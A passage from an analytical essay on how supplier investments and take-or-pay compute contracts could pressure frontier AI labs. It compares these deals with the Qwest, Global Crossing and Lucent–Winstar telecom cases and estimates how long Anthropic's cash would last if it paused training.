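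Companies must also disclose their dealings with related parties, which include businesses they partly own and can significantly influence. AMD (2026) reported that in the quarter to June 2026 it bought $594 million of services such as chip assembly and testing from companies in which it held such stakes. It owed them $569 million and had lent one of them $100 million. Accountants normally presume significant influence once an investor has 20 percent of the votes. Google's stake in Anthropic is smaller than that, and the shares Anthropic created for its suppliers carry few votes. Google may therefore not have to report its sales to Anthropic in this way, in which case outsiders would have to estimate them.

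### The $10 billion deal in both companies' books

In the invented deal, a supplier pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab buys $10 billion of capacity from the supplier over five years. In this example, the shares are worth their price, the capacity costs the supplier $1.2 billion a year to build and run, and neither company pays tax. The table leaves out what the lab earns from its own customers.

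| | Supplier's cash | Supplier's profit | Supplier's stake in the lab | Lab's cash | Lab's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the deal | −$10 billion | 0 | +$10 billion | +$10 billion | 0 |
| Each of the five years | +$0.8 billion | +$0.8 billion | No change | −$2 billion | −$2 billion |
| Total after five years | −$6 billion | +$4 billion | $10 billion | 0 | −$10 billion |

Neither company reports revenue or profit on the first day, because the supplier has swapped cash for shares and the lab has raised money from a shareholder. Over the following five years, the supplier reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, although it ends up with $6 billion less cash than it started with.

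Together, the two companies have spent $6 billion on chips, buildings and power, and they earn nothing until an outside customer pays. If the lab sells what it makes with the capacity for $2.5 billion a year, it earns $500 million a year after paying the supplier. If it sells nothing and fails, the supplier writes off its $10 billion of shares and ends up $6 billion worse off. The supplier's past revenue is still $10 billion, because its accounts record the loss as an investment loss, not as a reversal of sales.

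Now suppose that in the third year new investors buy shares in the lab at twice the original price. The supplier's stake is then worth $20 billion, so the supplier reports a gain of $10 billion. Its profit that year is $10.8 billion, of which only $800 million came from selling capacity. Its revenue is still $2 billion, and it has received no extra cash. The lab's profit doesn't change.

AMD reports gains and losses on its stakes in private companies as "other income", separately from operating profit. It changes the recorded value of the stakes after an observable event, such as a new funding round, or when they lose value. The gains don't appear in revenue or operating profit, but an investor who looks only at the final profit figure may mistake them for income from selling chips.

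### Capacity swaps at Qwest and Global Crossing

Critics who call the AI deals round-trip revenue are often thinking of the telecom companies of 2000 and 2001. Telephone and internet carriers had laid more fibre-optic cable than they could fill, and some began to sell capacity to one another. They usually sold an irrevocable right to use capacity for a set period, often 20 years or more.

Qwest, one of the largest American carriers, needed capacity sales to reach the growth it had promised investors. When demand weakened, it agreed to buy capacity from other companies if they would buy from Qwest. It reported its sales as revenue immediately. Carriers in these swaps recorded their purchases as long-term investments, according to Tech Monitor, so the cost did not reduce profit at the time. Two carriers that swapped $100 million of capacity could each report $100 million of sales, even though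 neither had gained any money.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2004), which regulates US financial markets, charged Qwest with fraud, alleging that it had wrongly reported more than $3.8 billion of revenue from swaps, equipment sales and other sources between 1999 and 2002. Qwest should have spread the revenue from capacity deals over the life of the contracts or reported none. It paid a $250 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

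According to a later SEC complaint against former Qwest executives (SEC, 2008), Qwest sold $109 million of capacity to the carrier Cable & Wireless in late 2000 but did not have the capacity the buyer wanted. The SEC alleged that an executive promised by email to exchange the capacity later and hid the promise from the auditors, and that Qwest reported $108 million of revenue at once. Qwest also reported $85.5 million from a swap with Enron. The contract was dated the last day of the quarter, but the companies finished it a day later.

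Qwest announced in its November *Form 8-K* (2002) that it would reverse $950 million of revenue from capacity exchanges and spread another $531 million, from cash sales, over the life of the contracts. The corrections grew as the review went on. According to Tech Monitor, Qwest eventually planned to cut its 2001 revenue by $1.33 billion, or about 7 percent, and its 2000 revenue by $889 million.

Global Crossing, which was building a worldwide fibre network, is a more useful comparison for AI because it exchanged cash under separate contracts and reported its official revenue cautiously. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2005) describes how, by early 2001, the company often could not sell capacity to a carrier without buying a similar amount from it. In the first quarter of 2001, it collected $375 million from such deals and bought $383 million of capacity in return.

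Global Crossing's official accounts spread each sale over the life of the contract, so the swaps added almost nothing to its official profit. But stock analysts paid more attention to "Cash Revenue", a measure the company had invented, which counted all the cash at once. The swaps made up 23 percent of Cash Revenue in the first quarter and 32 percent in the second. Without them, the company's preferred measure of profit would have shown a loss of $43 million for the second quarter instead of a gain of $472 million.

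The swaps also made the company's cash flow look better. Global Crossing counted the cash it received as operating cash flow and the cash it paid as long-term investment. It reported that operations brought in $21 million in the first quarter, when without the swaps they would have used $354 million.

Some of the capacity Global Crossing bought was of doubtful use. In four deals it had not decided which capacity it was buying, and in five it planned to resell the capacity but never did. The company had told investors how much it bought from and sold to the same carriers, but the SEC faulted it for not explaining that many of the sales depended on the purchases and that it probably couldn't sustain them. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. It later agreed to an order to stop such violations, and three executives paid $100,000 each, all without admitting or denying the findings.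 Unlike Qwest, the company did not have to reverse any revenue under the settlement.

### Are the AI deals round trips?

Grogan (2026) makes the fullest version of the charge in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a paper that predicted the decline of the frontier labs. In Grogan's account, a cloud company invests in a lab at a price it sets itself, and the lab spends the money on that company's cloud. High spending makes the lab look valuable, so the next investors pay more. By February 2026, Amazon valued its first $8 billion of investment in Anthropic at $60.6 billion. It classed the stake as a "Level 3" asset, meaning it used its own models and assumptions to value the shares because they had no market price.

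Zitron (2026) describes a longer chain of payments in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*. Nvidia funds OpenAI, which rents Nvidia chips from cloud companies. The cloud companies buy servers from manufacturers in Taiwan, which buy the chips from Nvidia. Zitron rejects the usual defence that many other customers are also buying chips and computing time.

The public record does not show that these deals share the features that made the Qwest swaps fraudulent. No one has produced evidence of secret side agreements or false dates, and the two sides exchange different things. Two carriers that swap similar capacity may both end up with capacity they do not need, whereas a lab sells shares to get compute it needs to train models and serve customers.

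Outside customers pay for at least some of that use. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a paper by three Bank of Italy economists, reports that labs earn most of their revenue by charging businesses for access to their models and by selling subscriptions. It also cites high use of existing data centres. By its calculations, at current prices and rates of use, the services from new AI data centres could soon add about as much to US output as building them has.

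High chip use is limited evidence of customer demand, because chips are also busy when they are training a lab's next model, work that no customer is paying for. At the lab whose accounts Gan examined, serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of compute spending. The lab may cover the rest from its sales, but if it uses investors' money, part of the supplier's revenue depends on investors' confidence in the lab's future, and the supplier may be one of those investors.

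Even if Anthropic spent all the money from Amazon's latest offer with Amazon, that money would cover less than a quarter of the spending that Anthropic promised in return.

Grogan's point about valuations is also weaker than it seems. Any company that owns shares without a market price has to estimate their value, so the Level 3 label means the value is uncertain, not that it is inflated. Grogan accepts that a cloud company can gain from later funding rounds without taking part in them. In that case, other investors, who earn nothing from selling compute, paid the higher prices with their own money. When a lab lists its shares, the market sets the price, which is why AMD moved some of its holdings out of Level 3 in 2026.

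The larger prediction has also fared badly. Grogan wrote in March 2026 that the circular structure behind the labs' valuations was collapsing, but by April Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than three times its level at the end of 2025. Anthropic could not have produced that growth simply by sending Amazon's money back to Amazon, because a supplier's investment never counts as a lab's revenue.

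One of Grogan's arguments still holds. An ordinary investor wants a lab to spend as little on compute as possible. A supplier that also owns shares earns money when the lab spends more, so it has less reason to object to waste. Zitron's concern about the lack of other customers also holds, though it is about risk, not false accounting. A cloud company that sells mainly to two labs can report its revenue correctly and still lose most of it if those labs fail.

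### Growth that rests on supplier money

A supplier's investment can help produce a lab's revenue, although it is never part of that revenue. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on capacity to serve its customers and charges them $800 million. The $800 million is real revenue from outside customers, but the lab can charge so little only because investors cover the other $200 million. The low price attracts customers and increases sales, and the lab uses that growth to persuade investors to pay more in the next funding round. If a lab paused scaling, its sales might level off just when it needed new money to keep its prices low.

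The lab would face the same pressure if the money came from a pension fund. But a supplier, unlike a pension fund, gets some of its investment back as revenue, which makes its shares more attractive and helps it fund more customers.

The supplier has to keep investing for these sales to keep growing. In the hypothetical deal, $10 billion pays for five years of sales at $2 billion a year. The supplier would have to invest another $10 billion to double those sales without outside customers. The SEC criticised Global Crossing for hiding a similar limit on its sales growth, which could continue only while the company could afford to keep buying from its customers.

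Qwest's revenue fell when such sales stopped. It reported $1.15 billion from capacity and equipment sales in the first half of 2001 and none in the first half of 2002, according to its *Form 8-K* of August 2002. The loss of those sales accounted for more than 70 percent of the fall in its total revenue. Not all of them were swaps, and Qwest's other business was also shrinking.

If a lab pauses training but keeps paying under a take-or-pay commitment, its supplier can go on reporting revenue for the capacity it provides, even if the lab leaves it idle. The supplier might have to stop only if the pause put the lab's ability to pay in doubt. The supplier's shares in the lab could lose value much sooner. If the pause led the lab's next investors to pay a lower share price, the supplier would report a loss on its stake that quarter, even if the lab had paid every bill on time.

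## What happened when telecom suppliers financed their customers

Between 1998 and 2002, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent billions of dollars to young telecom carriers to buy their products. Many carriers built more network than they could fill and went bankrupt, and the equipment makers lost much of what they had lent. This episode is the closest historical test of the lock-in claim, because at least one carrier, Winstar, tried to cut its spending while it was running out of cash and still depended on a supplier's money. No telecom carrier tried to stop for safety reasons, so the episode shows how a supplier treated a customer that wanted to buy less, which is only part of what a lab would face if it thought its next model was dangerous.

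### Why Lucent and Nortel lent

Lucent, spun off from the phone company AT&T in 1996, was the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, and the Canadian company Nortel was one of its main rivals. Lucent lent partly because some customers insisted. Some carriers would consider only suppliers that arranged long-term financing for them, according to Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001), its annual report. Cisco also lent to carriers to secure orders, according to InternetNews' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*, and Nortel warned investors in its *Form 10-K* for 2001 that some competitors had more money for customer loans than it did.

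Lucent also needed the sales. Investors liked annual revenue growth above 10 percent, and loans to customers helped Lucent achieve it. The corporate finance magazine Treasury & Risk (2002) described a sales team that closed unprofitable deals and ignored warnings that customers might not pay.

Lucent planned to sell the loans to banks and other investors, which would free it to lend more, but this plan could work only while investors wanted telecom debt.

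In September 2000, Lucent had $8.1 billion of customer financing commitments, the figure usually quoted, but its customers had used only $2 billion and did not yet qualify for another $2.2 billion. The Lucent figures in the table below include guarantees. The Nortel figures come from Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* for 2003.

| | Lucent, September 2000 | Lucent, September 2001 | Nortel, December 2002 |
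|---|---|---|---|
| In use by customers | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Promised but unused | $6.1 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Set aside for losses | — | $2.1 billion | $0.8 billion |

Lucent cut its financing commitments during the first year of the collapse, but the amount customers had borrowed rose by half. Both companies eventually expected to lose at least 70% of the money they had lent, though Lucent later recovered slightly more than it had expected.

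### Lucent's credit line for Winstar

Winstar sold phone and internet service to businesses. It connected their buildings with rooftop radio antennas and was building a global network to carry the traffic. Its yearly losses grew from $83 million in 1996 to $870 million in 2000, according to *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc.* (Rosenthal, 2005), the bankruptcy court's ruling on Winstar's collapse.

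In October 1998 Winstar and Lucent signed two linked contracts. Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line, secured on nearly all of Winstar's assets, and agreed to build its network. Winstar agreed to buy at least 65 percent of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70 percent after that. According to the appeals court's opinion, *In re Winstar Communications* (Sloviter, 2009), missing the quota would have cost Winstar at most $3 million a year. That penalty was tiny compared with purchases worth hundreds of millions, and Lucent did not enforce it. Lucent's real leverage came from Winstar's need for new money from it every quarter.

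Some of that money went in a circle. Lucent lacked the skills to build the whole network, so it hired a Winstar subsidiary to do much of the work. The subsidiary billed Lucent, Lucent billed Winstar for the same amount, Winstar borrowed that amount from Lucent to pay the bill, and Lucent passed the money to the subsidiary. About $325 million reached the subsidiary this way between January 1999 and October 2000. In effect, Lucent was lending Winstar the cash to pay Winstar's own staff. Lucent had too little control over the work to count any of this money as revenue, and within months it wanted to end the arrangement.

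Lucent expected Winstar to repay the loans by borrowing from someone else or selling more shares, not out of its revenue. In May 2000 Winstar borrowed $1.15 billion from a group of banks and used that and other funds to repay the $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. Lucent immediately opened a second $2 billion credit line. The new contract limited Winstar's capital spending to $1.3 billion a year. If Winstar owed more than $500 million, Lucent could send a "refinance notice" telling it to find another lender. Any additional money the banks lent Winstar had to go to Lucent.

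### The purchases of September 2000

On average, Winstar bought eight times as much Lucent equipment in the last month of a quarter as in other months. Lucent used these late-quarter orders to make up for shortfalls in its quarterly results.

In mid-September 2000, Lucent's sales staff wanted at least $110 million of orders from Winstar before the quarter closed. They acknowledged in one email that Winstar's executives were "vehement that they are out of money" and that $87 million of goods from earlier deals was sitting in Winstar's warehouses. Winstar was trying to cut its spending to stay within the limit in its contract with Lucent. Winstar executive David Ackerman wrote that the company would have to halt all new capital spending immediately and let contractors go, and asked how much it was still supposed to spend on Lucent.

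Lucent then refused to pay a $65.5 million bill for work that Winstar's subsidiary had already done. Winstar's president, Nathan Kantor, replied that the refusal would affect how much Winstar could help Lucent that quarter. Six days after the refusal, Lucent agreed to pay on condition that Winstar accept new terms for future work. By the end of the month, Winstar had committed to about $212 million of purchases.

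The largest sale was a $135 million pool of software, of which Winstar could use less than $20 million. Lucent's first proposal, nine days earlier, had been for $25 million. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2005) alleged that Lucent staff promised Winstar $80 million of credits and lower prices on other equipment, in letters falsely dated to October, which kept the promises from Lucent's accountants. The sale made up 26 percent of Lucent's pre-tax profit for the quarter, and Lucent later had to reverse it.

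Rosenthal and the SEC disagree about which company had more power over the other. According to the SEC, Ackerman knew how badly Lucent needed the sale and used that to win concessions. Rosenthal acknowledged that Winstar's own conduct was sometimes just as questionable, but concluded that Lucent had bullied a smaller company. In both accounts, Winstar bought software it mostly did not need because Lucent needed the revenue. The concessions also encouraged more buying, because Winstar could use $35 million of the credits only for further purchases.

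The September deals also pushed Winstar's debt to Lucent above $500 million, which allowed Lucent to send the refinance notice. Rosenthal found that they took Winstar over its spending limit too. Lucent had set that limit to protect its loan, but its sales staff had pressed Winstar to exceed it.

### How Lucent cut off the money

By then investors were abandoning telecom. Shares in new broadband carriers fell an average of 87 percent between March 2000 and the end of the year. Lucent tried to sell its Winstar loan to the Bank of New York in September, but markets fell sharply on the day the executives met and the sale never happened.

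Lucent was also short of money. It burned through $2.2 billion in the last three months of 2000, according to Treasury & Risk, and had to arrange $6.5 billion of new financing early in 2001 (Los Angeles Times, *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*).

By November 2000 Winstar owed Lucent $690 million. Lucent drafted the refinance notice, and its staff wrote in a memo that Winstar would probably have to disclose it, that other investors might stay away, and that Winstar's interest bill could rise by as much as $62 million a year. Lucent held the notice back. Winstar had just arranged to borrow $200 million from Siemens, another equipment maker, and asked to keep at least half of it. Lucent's contract entitled it to the whole sum, but Lucent also threatened to stop lending altogether, which Rosenthal found it had no right to do. On December 7 Winstar paid Lucent $188.2 million and raised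 $270 million from new shareholders. Rosenthal concluded that Winstar's debts by then exceeded its assets by about $1.6 billion.

Winstar asked for another $62 million in late December. Lucent's finance chief wanted to refuse, but the company's lawyers advised that Winstar was entitled to the money. "We can make their lives miserable for a couple of days," wrote Ben Verwaayen, Lucent's vice-chairman, who accepted that Lucent had to pay. By February, Winstar's staff doubted the company could last until the end of March, when they expected the next payment from Lucent. Winstar requested $62 million on March 27, 2001. Lucent refused, citing a missing form that the two companies had stopped using two years earlier. Winstar filed for bankruptcy on April 18 and sued Lucent the same day.

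Winstar's collapse mostly followed the usual account of vendor lending, in which easy credit leads to overbuilding, the supplier withdraws its credit, the customer fails, and the supplier takes the loss. In that account the supplier withdraws after the customer misses a payment, but Lucent stopped funding Winstar first, partly because it was short of cash itself. Winstar did not have to start repaying its loan until 2005, and Rosenthal's ruling mentions no missed interest. A lab could therefore lose its supplier's money through no fault of its own.

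Lucent's refusal probably only hastened Winstar's failure. At the rate Winstar lost money in 2000, $62 million would have lasted it less than a month. It had also borrowed far more from banks and bondholders than from Lucent.

### What the courts decided

After 21 days of testimony, Rosenthal found that Lucent had forced Winstar to buy goods "well before the equipment was needed", and in many cases goods it never needed. In March 2001 Winstar's warehouses held about $244 million of Lucent equipment. Winstar, by then bankrupt, sold that equipment in December for about a penny on the dollar.

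Much of the lawsuit concerned the $188.2 million from Siemens. Under US law, the trustee of a bankrupt company can usually recover certain payments the company made to a creditor in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. Winstar had paid Lucent 132 days before filing, but the period is a year if the creditor was an "insider", which normally means someone like a director or a major partner. Lucent argued that a lender counted as an insider only if it ran the borrower's daily business. It said it had merely bargained hard and used its contractual rights.

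On appeal, Lucent disputed only the legal meaning of the facts. Sloviter rejected its argument, holding that a close relationship was enough to make a lender an insider if the two companies were not dealing as independent businesses would. The opinion contrasts Lucent, which had used its power to make its borrower buy things, with a bank that forced a roofing company to mortgage its property by threatening to shut it down. The bank was not an insider because it only wanted the company to pay its debt.

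Debt of any kind can leave a customer unable to slow down, but in the Winstar case the lender also pushed the customer to keep buying. A bank that worries about a borrower usually wants it to spend less. Lucent's finance staff wanted that too, but its sales staff wanted Winstar to spend more, and for two years the sales staff mostly got their way.

Lucent had to return the $188.2 million, as Courthouse News reported. Rosenthal also awarded Winstar's estate $55.8 million for the bill that Lucent had refused to pay. The courts moved Lucent's remaining claim behind those of other creditors, which made it worthless, according to the consulting firm Fulcrum (2009). The decision gives suppliers a reason not to treat their customers this way. But it came eight years after the bankruptcy and mainly benefited Winstar's other creditors, whereas a lab under similar pressure would need help while it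 was still in business.

### What the lending cost the suppliers

In its 2001 financial year, Lucent set aside $2.2 billion for customers that might not pay. About $1.3 billion of that was for three projects, including Winstar and One.Tel, an Australian mobile carrier that collapsed six weeks after Winstar. Lucent ended up owning One.Tel's network, which it had almost finished building. Nortel set aside $767 million for unpaid bills and customer loans in a single quarter of 2001, according to Tech Monitor.

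The suppliers lost much more in sales than on bad loans. Lucent's revenue fell by 26 percent in its 2001 financial year, to $21.3 billion, according to The Register's *$8.8bn loss but Lucent predicts return to profit in 2002* (2001). That drop of about $7.5 billion was more than three times what Lucent had set aside for bad loans. Nortel's revenue fell from $28 billion in 2000 to $17.5 billion in 2001, according to CRN's *Nortel Reports Sharp Revenue Drop; New CEO Eyes Recovery*.

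Customer loans explain only part of that fall, since established carriers that had never needed a supplier's credit were also cutting back. But loans can make a fall steeper by bringing orders forward. If Winstar buys next year's switches this September, Lucent reports higher sales this year and lower sales next year, unless it persuades Winstar to buy early again. ITBusiness.ca's *Nortel vs. the dirty last mile* reported the view that customers had stopped buying from Nortel because its generous terms had left them with stockpiles of equipment.

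### How the AI deals compare

About five-sixths of Lucent's commitments in 2000 were loans, and the rest were guarantees. Lucent's threats worked because Winstar had to repay its loans and could not count on new ones. A lab that has sold shares to Amazon or Nvidia doesn't have to pay the money back, and it can spend the cash even if the supplier is unhappy. A supplier also gains little leverage from a guarantee already in force. If Nvidia tried to withdraw its support for a finished building in Ohio, it would break its promise to the project's owner and lenders.

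Broadcom's agreement to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay its rent is much closer to Lucent's credit line. It is five times as large as all of Lucent's commitments, before adjusting for inflation. Anthropic would be in Winstar's position only if it could not pay the rent from its own revenue or from other investors. Broadcom's contractual obligation to lend gives Anthropic some protection, but Lucent was also obliged to lend to Winstar and refused. By the time a judge ruled against Lucent, Winstar had been out of business for years.

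Today's AI suppliers are also much stronger financially. In early 2001 Lucent could not sell more shares and had no profits to pay for research, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine. Nvidia, Amazon and Google are among the most profitable companies in the world, so they are less likely than Lucent was to cut off a customer because they need cash. The neoclouds and data-centre developers that stand between suppliers and labs are more like Lucent, since many depend on borrowed money. If their lenders pressed them for repayment, they would be less able to excuse a lab from paying rent.

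AI chips are also used much more heavily than telecom equipment was. Carriers bought equipment ahead of demand that often never came, while AI companies report more demand than they can serve. During a pause, a lab might therefore find other users for its chips, whereas Winstar could find almost no buyers for its spare switches. This comparison slightly overstates AI's advantage, because some of the chips' current use is the training that a pause would end.

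Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, so whoever bought it cheaply after the crash could wait for traffic to grow. AI chips age much faster. Anthropic agreed to rent its Google chips for five years, so leaving them idle for a year would waste a fifth of the rental. The electronics that Lucent and Nortel sold also lost value quickly, as the sale of Winstar's inventory shows, and Nortel warned that it might have to compete with used equipment from failed carriers. If a large lab failed, its chips could similarly compete with Nvidia's new ones, which gives Nvidia a reason to help a struggling lab survive.

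Suppliers now depend on far fewer customers. Lucent sold to 50 large carriers worldwide, and Winstar's $690 million debt equaled about 2 percent of Lucent's yearly revenue, so Lucent could afford to let Winstar fail. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for buildings that a single lab will rent. A supplier with that much at stake has a strong reason to renegotiate with a lab that cannot pay, which would give the lab more bargaining power than Winstar had. But the supplier would also have more reason to object if the lab wanted to order less, because it depends more on that lab's future orders.

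Lucent's sales staff cared about what Winstar bought but seemed not to mind whether Winstar used it. If AI suppliers behaved the same way, they would have little reason to object when a lab stopped training but kept taking the capacity it had ordered. A lab that tried to postpone or cancel deliveries would face the kind of pressure Winstar faced in September 2000, and its ability to resist would depend on whether it needed the supplier's money that quarter.

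## How fixed compute bills make a lab need growth

Winstar could not easily refuse Lucent in September 2000 because it needed Lucent's money to get through the quarter. A frontier lab would be in the same position only if its revenue and cash could not cover its bills. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it published enough figures to show roughly when that could happen. OpenAI is still private and has published much less.

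The danger of a take-or-pay commitment depends on what the lab's own customers have promised. A gym with a ten-year lease and monthly memberships can lose its members within weeks and still owe years of rent. If it leases twice the space it needs, it also has to find twice as many members to stay open. Anthropic has done something similar with compute.

### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of the new total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

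Anthropic's firmest compute commitments are its minimum spending agreements with three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimums at $121.3 billion for Google by July 2033, $110 billion for Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion for Microsoft by June 2033. Together they average about $34 billion a year. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

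Other parts of the total are less binding. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion comes from arrangements that Anthropic or its supplier can terminate, or that begin only if certain conditions are met. Anthropic's first contracts with SpaceX, for instance, cost $1.25 billion a month, but either side could end them on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). The total also excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under compute arrangements that have no fixed price yet.

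Anthropic's bills will rise steeply even if it signs no more contracts. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year. It is due to pay $70.7 billion in the following 12 months, almost 80 percent more, and an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

### What Anthropic's customers owe it

About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales. Even if collected all at once, that money would cover less than two months of the coming year's compute bill.

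Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must add customers and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. It also warns that it expects growth to slow and "cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all" (quoted in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026).

So far, customers have mostly bought more. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year. Customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). But customers who pay by use can cut their spending as quickly as they raised it. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies in "sticker shock" over their AI bills. Lower prices on new models and negotiated discounts reduced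 Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million.

Anthropic has tried to reduce this mismatch in two ways. It offers business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, so they are committed to paying Anthropic as it is committed to paying its suppliers. It also tries not to order too much compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute around a low-growth forecast, near the 10th percentile of its projections. If those forecasts are right, revenue has only about a one-in-ten chance of falling below that level. But the forecasts concern demand, and a lab that chose to stop training could fall below the 10th percentile regardless of demand. Amodei also made this statement before Anthropic signed most of its current contracts.

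### Calculating a pause runway

In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Calculating its pause runway is one way to check whether it could. Dividing cash by the yearly gap worked for the invented lab because its bill was flat, but Anthropic's bills rise, so they have to be added up over time.

Let K be the lab's cash when the pause begins. Let B(t), C(t) and R(t) be the totals of its compute bills, its other costs and its revenue from then until a later date t. The runway ends at the first date when

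B(t) + C(t) − R(t) > K

By that date, the lab has spent everything it had and everything it has earned since. The formula assumes the lab raises no new money and cancels nothing.

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments. Suppose it stopped training the next day and its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year. It is hard to know whether revenue would hold up without new models.

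In the first year, Anthropic would pay $70.7 billion for compute and earn $67.8 billion, so it would use $2.9 billion of its cash and have $129 billion left. If the remaining obligations to the end of 2030 are spread evenly, it would then pay $117.2 billion and use $49.4 billion of its cash each year. The $129 billion would last about another two years and seven months, until May 2030.

Spreading the bills evenly is probably a little pessimistic, because they are more likely to climb steadily as capacity arrives. If they rose by 25 percent a year but added up to the same total by the end of 2030, the cash would last until about September 2030.

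Anthropic also has to pay staff and other expenses. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter. Compute accounted for $9.9 billion of that, and another $3 billion or so was not cash, mainly pay in shares and a programme that matches employees' donations. The remaining $4.6 billion a quarter comes to about $18.5 billion a year. Adding this raises the gap to $21.4 billion in the first year and about $68 billion in each later year, and the cash runs out in May 2029, a year earlier than it would without these expenses.

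Anthropic (2026) then announced that investors had paid $93.5 billion in its public offering, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven suppliers, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Before fees, Anthropic raised $117.6 billion in total, almost as much as it already had.

The table gives the date the money would run out, with and without the share sale. In the last row, first-year revenue is a third below the third-quarter rate, and it falls by another third each year after that.

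| Case | With $131.9 billion (before the share sale) | With $249.5 billion (after it) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat revenue, compute bills only | May 2030 | $86 billion left at the end of 2030 |
| Flat revenue, all costs | May 2029 | $7 billion left at the end of 2030 |
| Revenue falls by a third each year, all costs | Around the end of July 2028 | August 2029 |

With the new money, Anthropic could just about pay its bills until the end of 2030 without any growth. Even if its revenue fell by a third every year, its cash would last almost three years. A one-year pause starting in October 2026, with flat revenue, would cost $21 billion, less than a tenth of its cash.

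These results are better for Anthropic than the size of its commitments suggests, mainly because it has kept nearly all the money it has raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and that its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in the first half of 2026. The pressure comes from future bills.

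For the same reason, a pause would cost more later. If revenue stayed at its current level, the gap would be $21 billion in the year from October 2026 and $68 billion in the year after that. Anthropic could respond to a sudden safety problem at far lower financial cost now than in 2028, when its models will presumably be more dangerous.

### What could make the runway shorter or longer

Some of the compute that has no fixed price would arrive before the end of 2030. Sean reports that Google is to supply extra chips between 2028 and 2031 for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, and that Anthropic leaves this amount out of its obligations. If Anthropic took all the chips and spread the cost evenly, its money would run out in early 2030, instead of leaving $7 billion at the end of that year. A lab that had paused might want to decline the chips, but whether it could would depend on the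 contract.

The calculation also leaves out several sources of money. Anthropic has $14.8 billion of unused credit and earns interest on its cash. It could also borrow from its suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists $42 billion of possible financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Some of Google's money may overlap with the shares it bought in November. Broadcom's loans alone would cover about seven months of the $68 billion gap, though Anthropic would have to repay them with 9 percent interest.

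Anthropic might also sell more shares. It raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, six months before the public offering, so it has had no trouble finding buyers while growing. During a pause it might have to accept a lower price. According to MarketWatch, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, would cut his valuation of Anthropic from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on compute before 2031 and its revenue did not keep up. Anthropic could still raise tens of billions of dollars after a fall of about a tenth. But Rolfes's scenario assumes that Anthropic keeps trying to grow. Investors could react much more harshly if it stopped, especially if the reason was that its next model was dangerous.

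### How much growth Anthropic needs

Anthropic would need average revenue of about $136 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030 to cover annual costs of $117 billion for compute and $18.5 billion for everything else without using its cash. That is twice its annualized third-quarter revenue. Revenue grew by 47 percent between the second quarter and the third, so two more quarters of growth at that rate would be enough.

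Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, gives a higher estimate, that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. He adds that the company could struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation. The gap between the two estimates narrows if the bills rise by 25 percent a year. Compute alone would then cost about $173 billion a year by late 2030, and Anthropic would need revenue of about $190 billion a year to cover all its costs. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 28 percent a year to reach that level. That is slow by Anthropic's standards but fast for a company of its size, and it would leave no profit for shareholders.

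Anthropic therefore needs to grow, but only by one or two doublings over four years, and it has enough cash to wait for them. The $900.9 billion total does not mean that the company must release a better model every few months or fail. A more plausible worry is that growth slows for commercial reasons, Anthropic runs down its cash, and a safety problem then appears when little is left.

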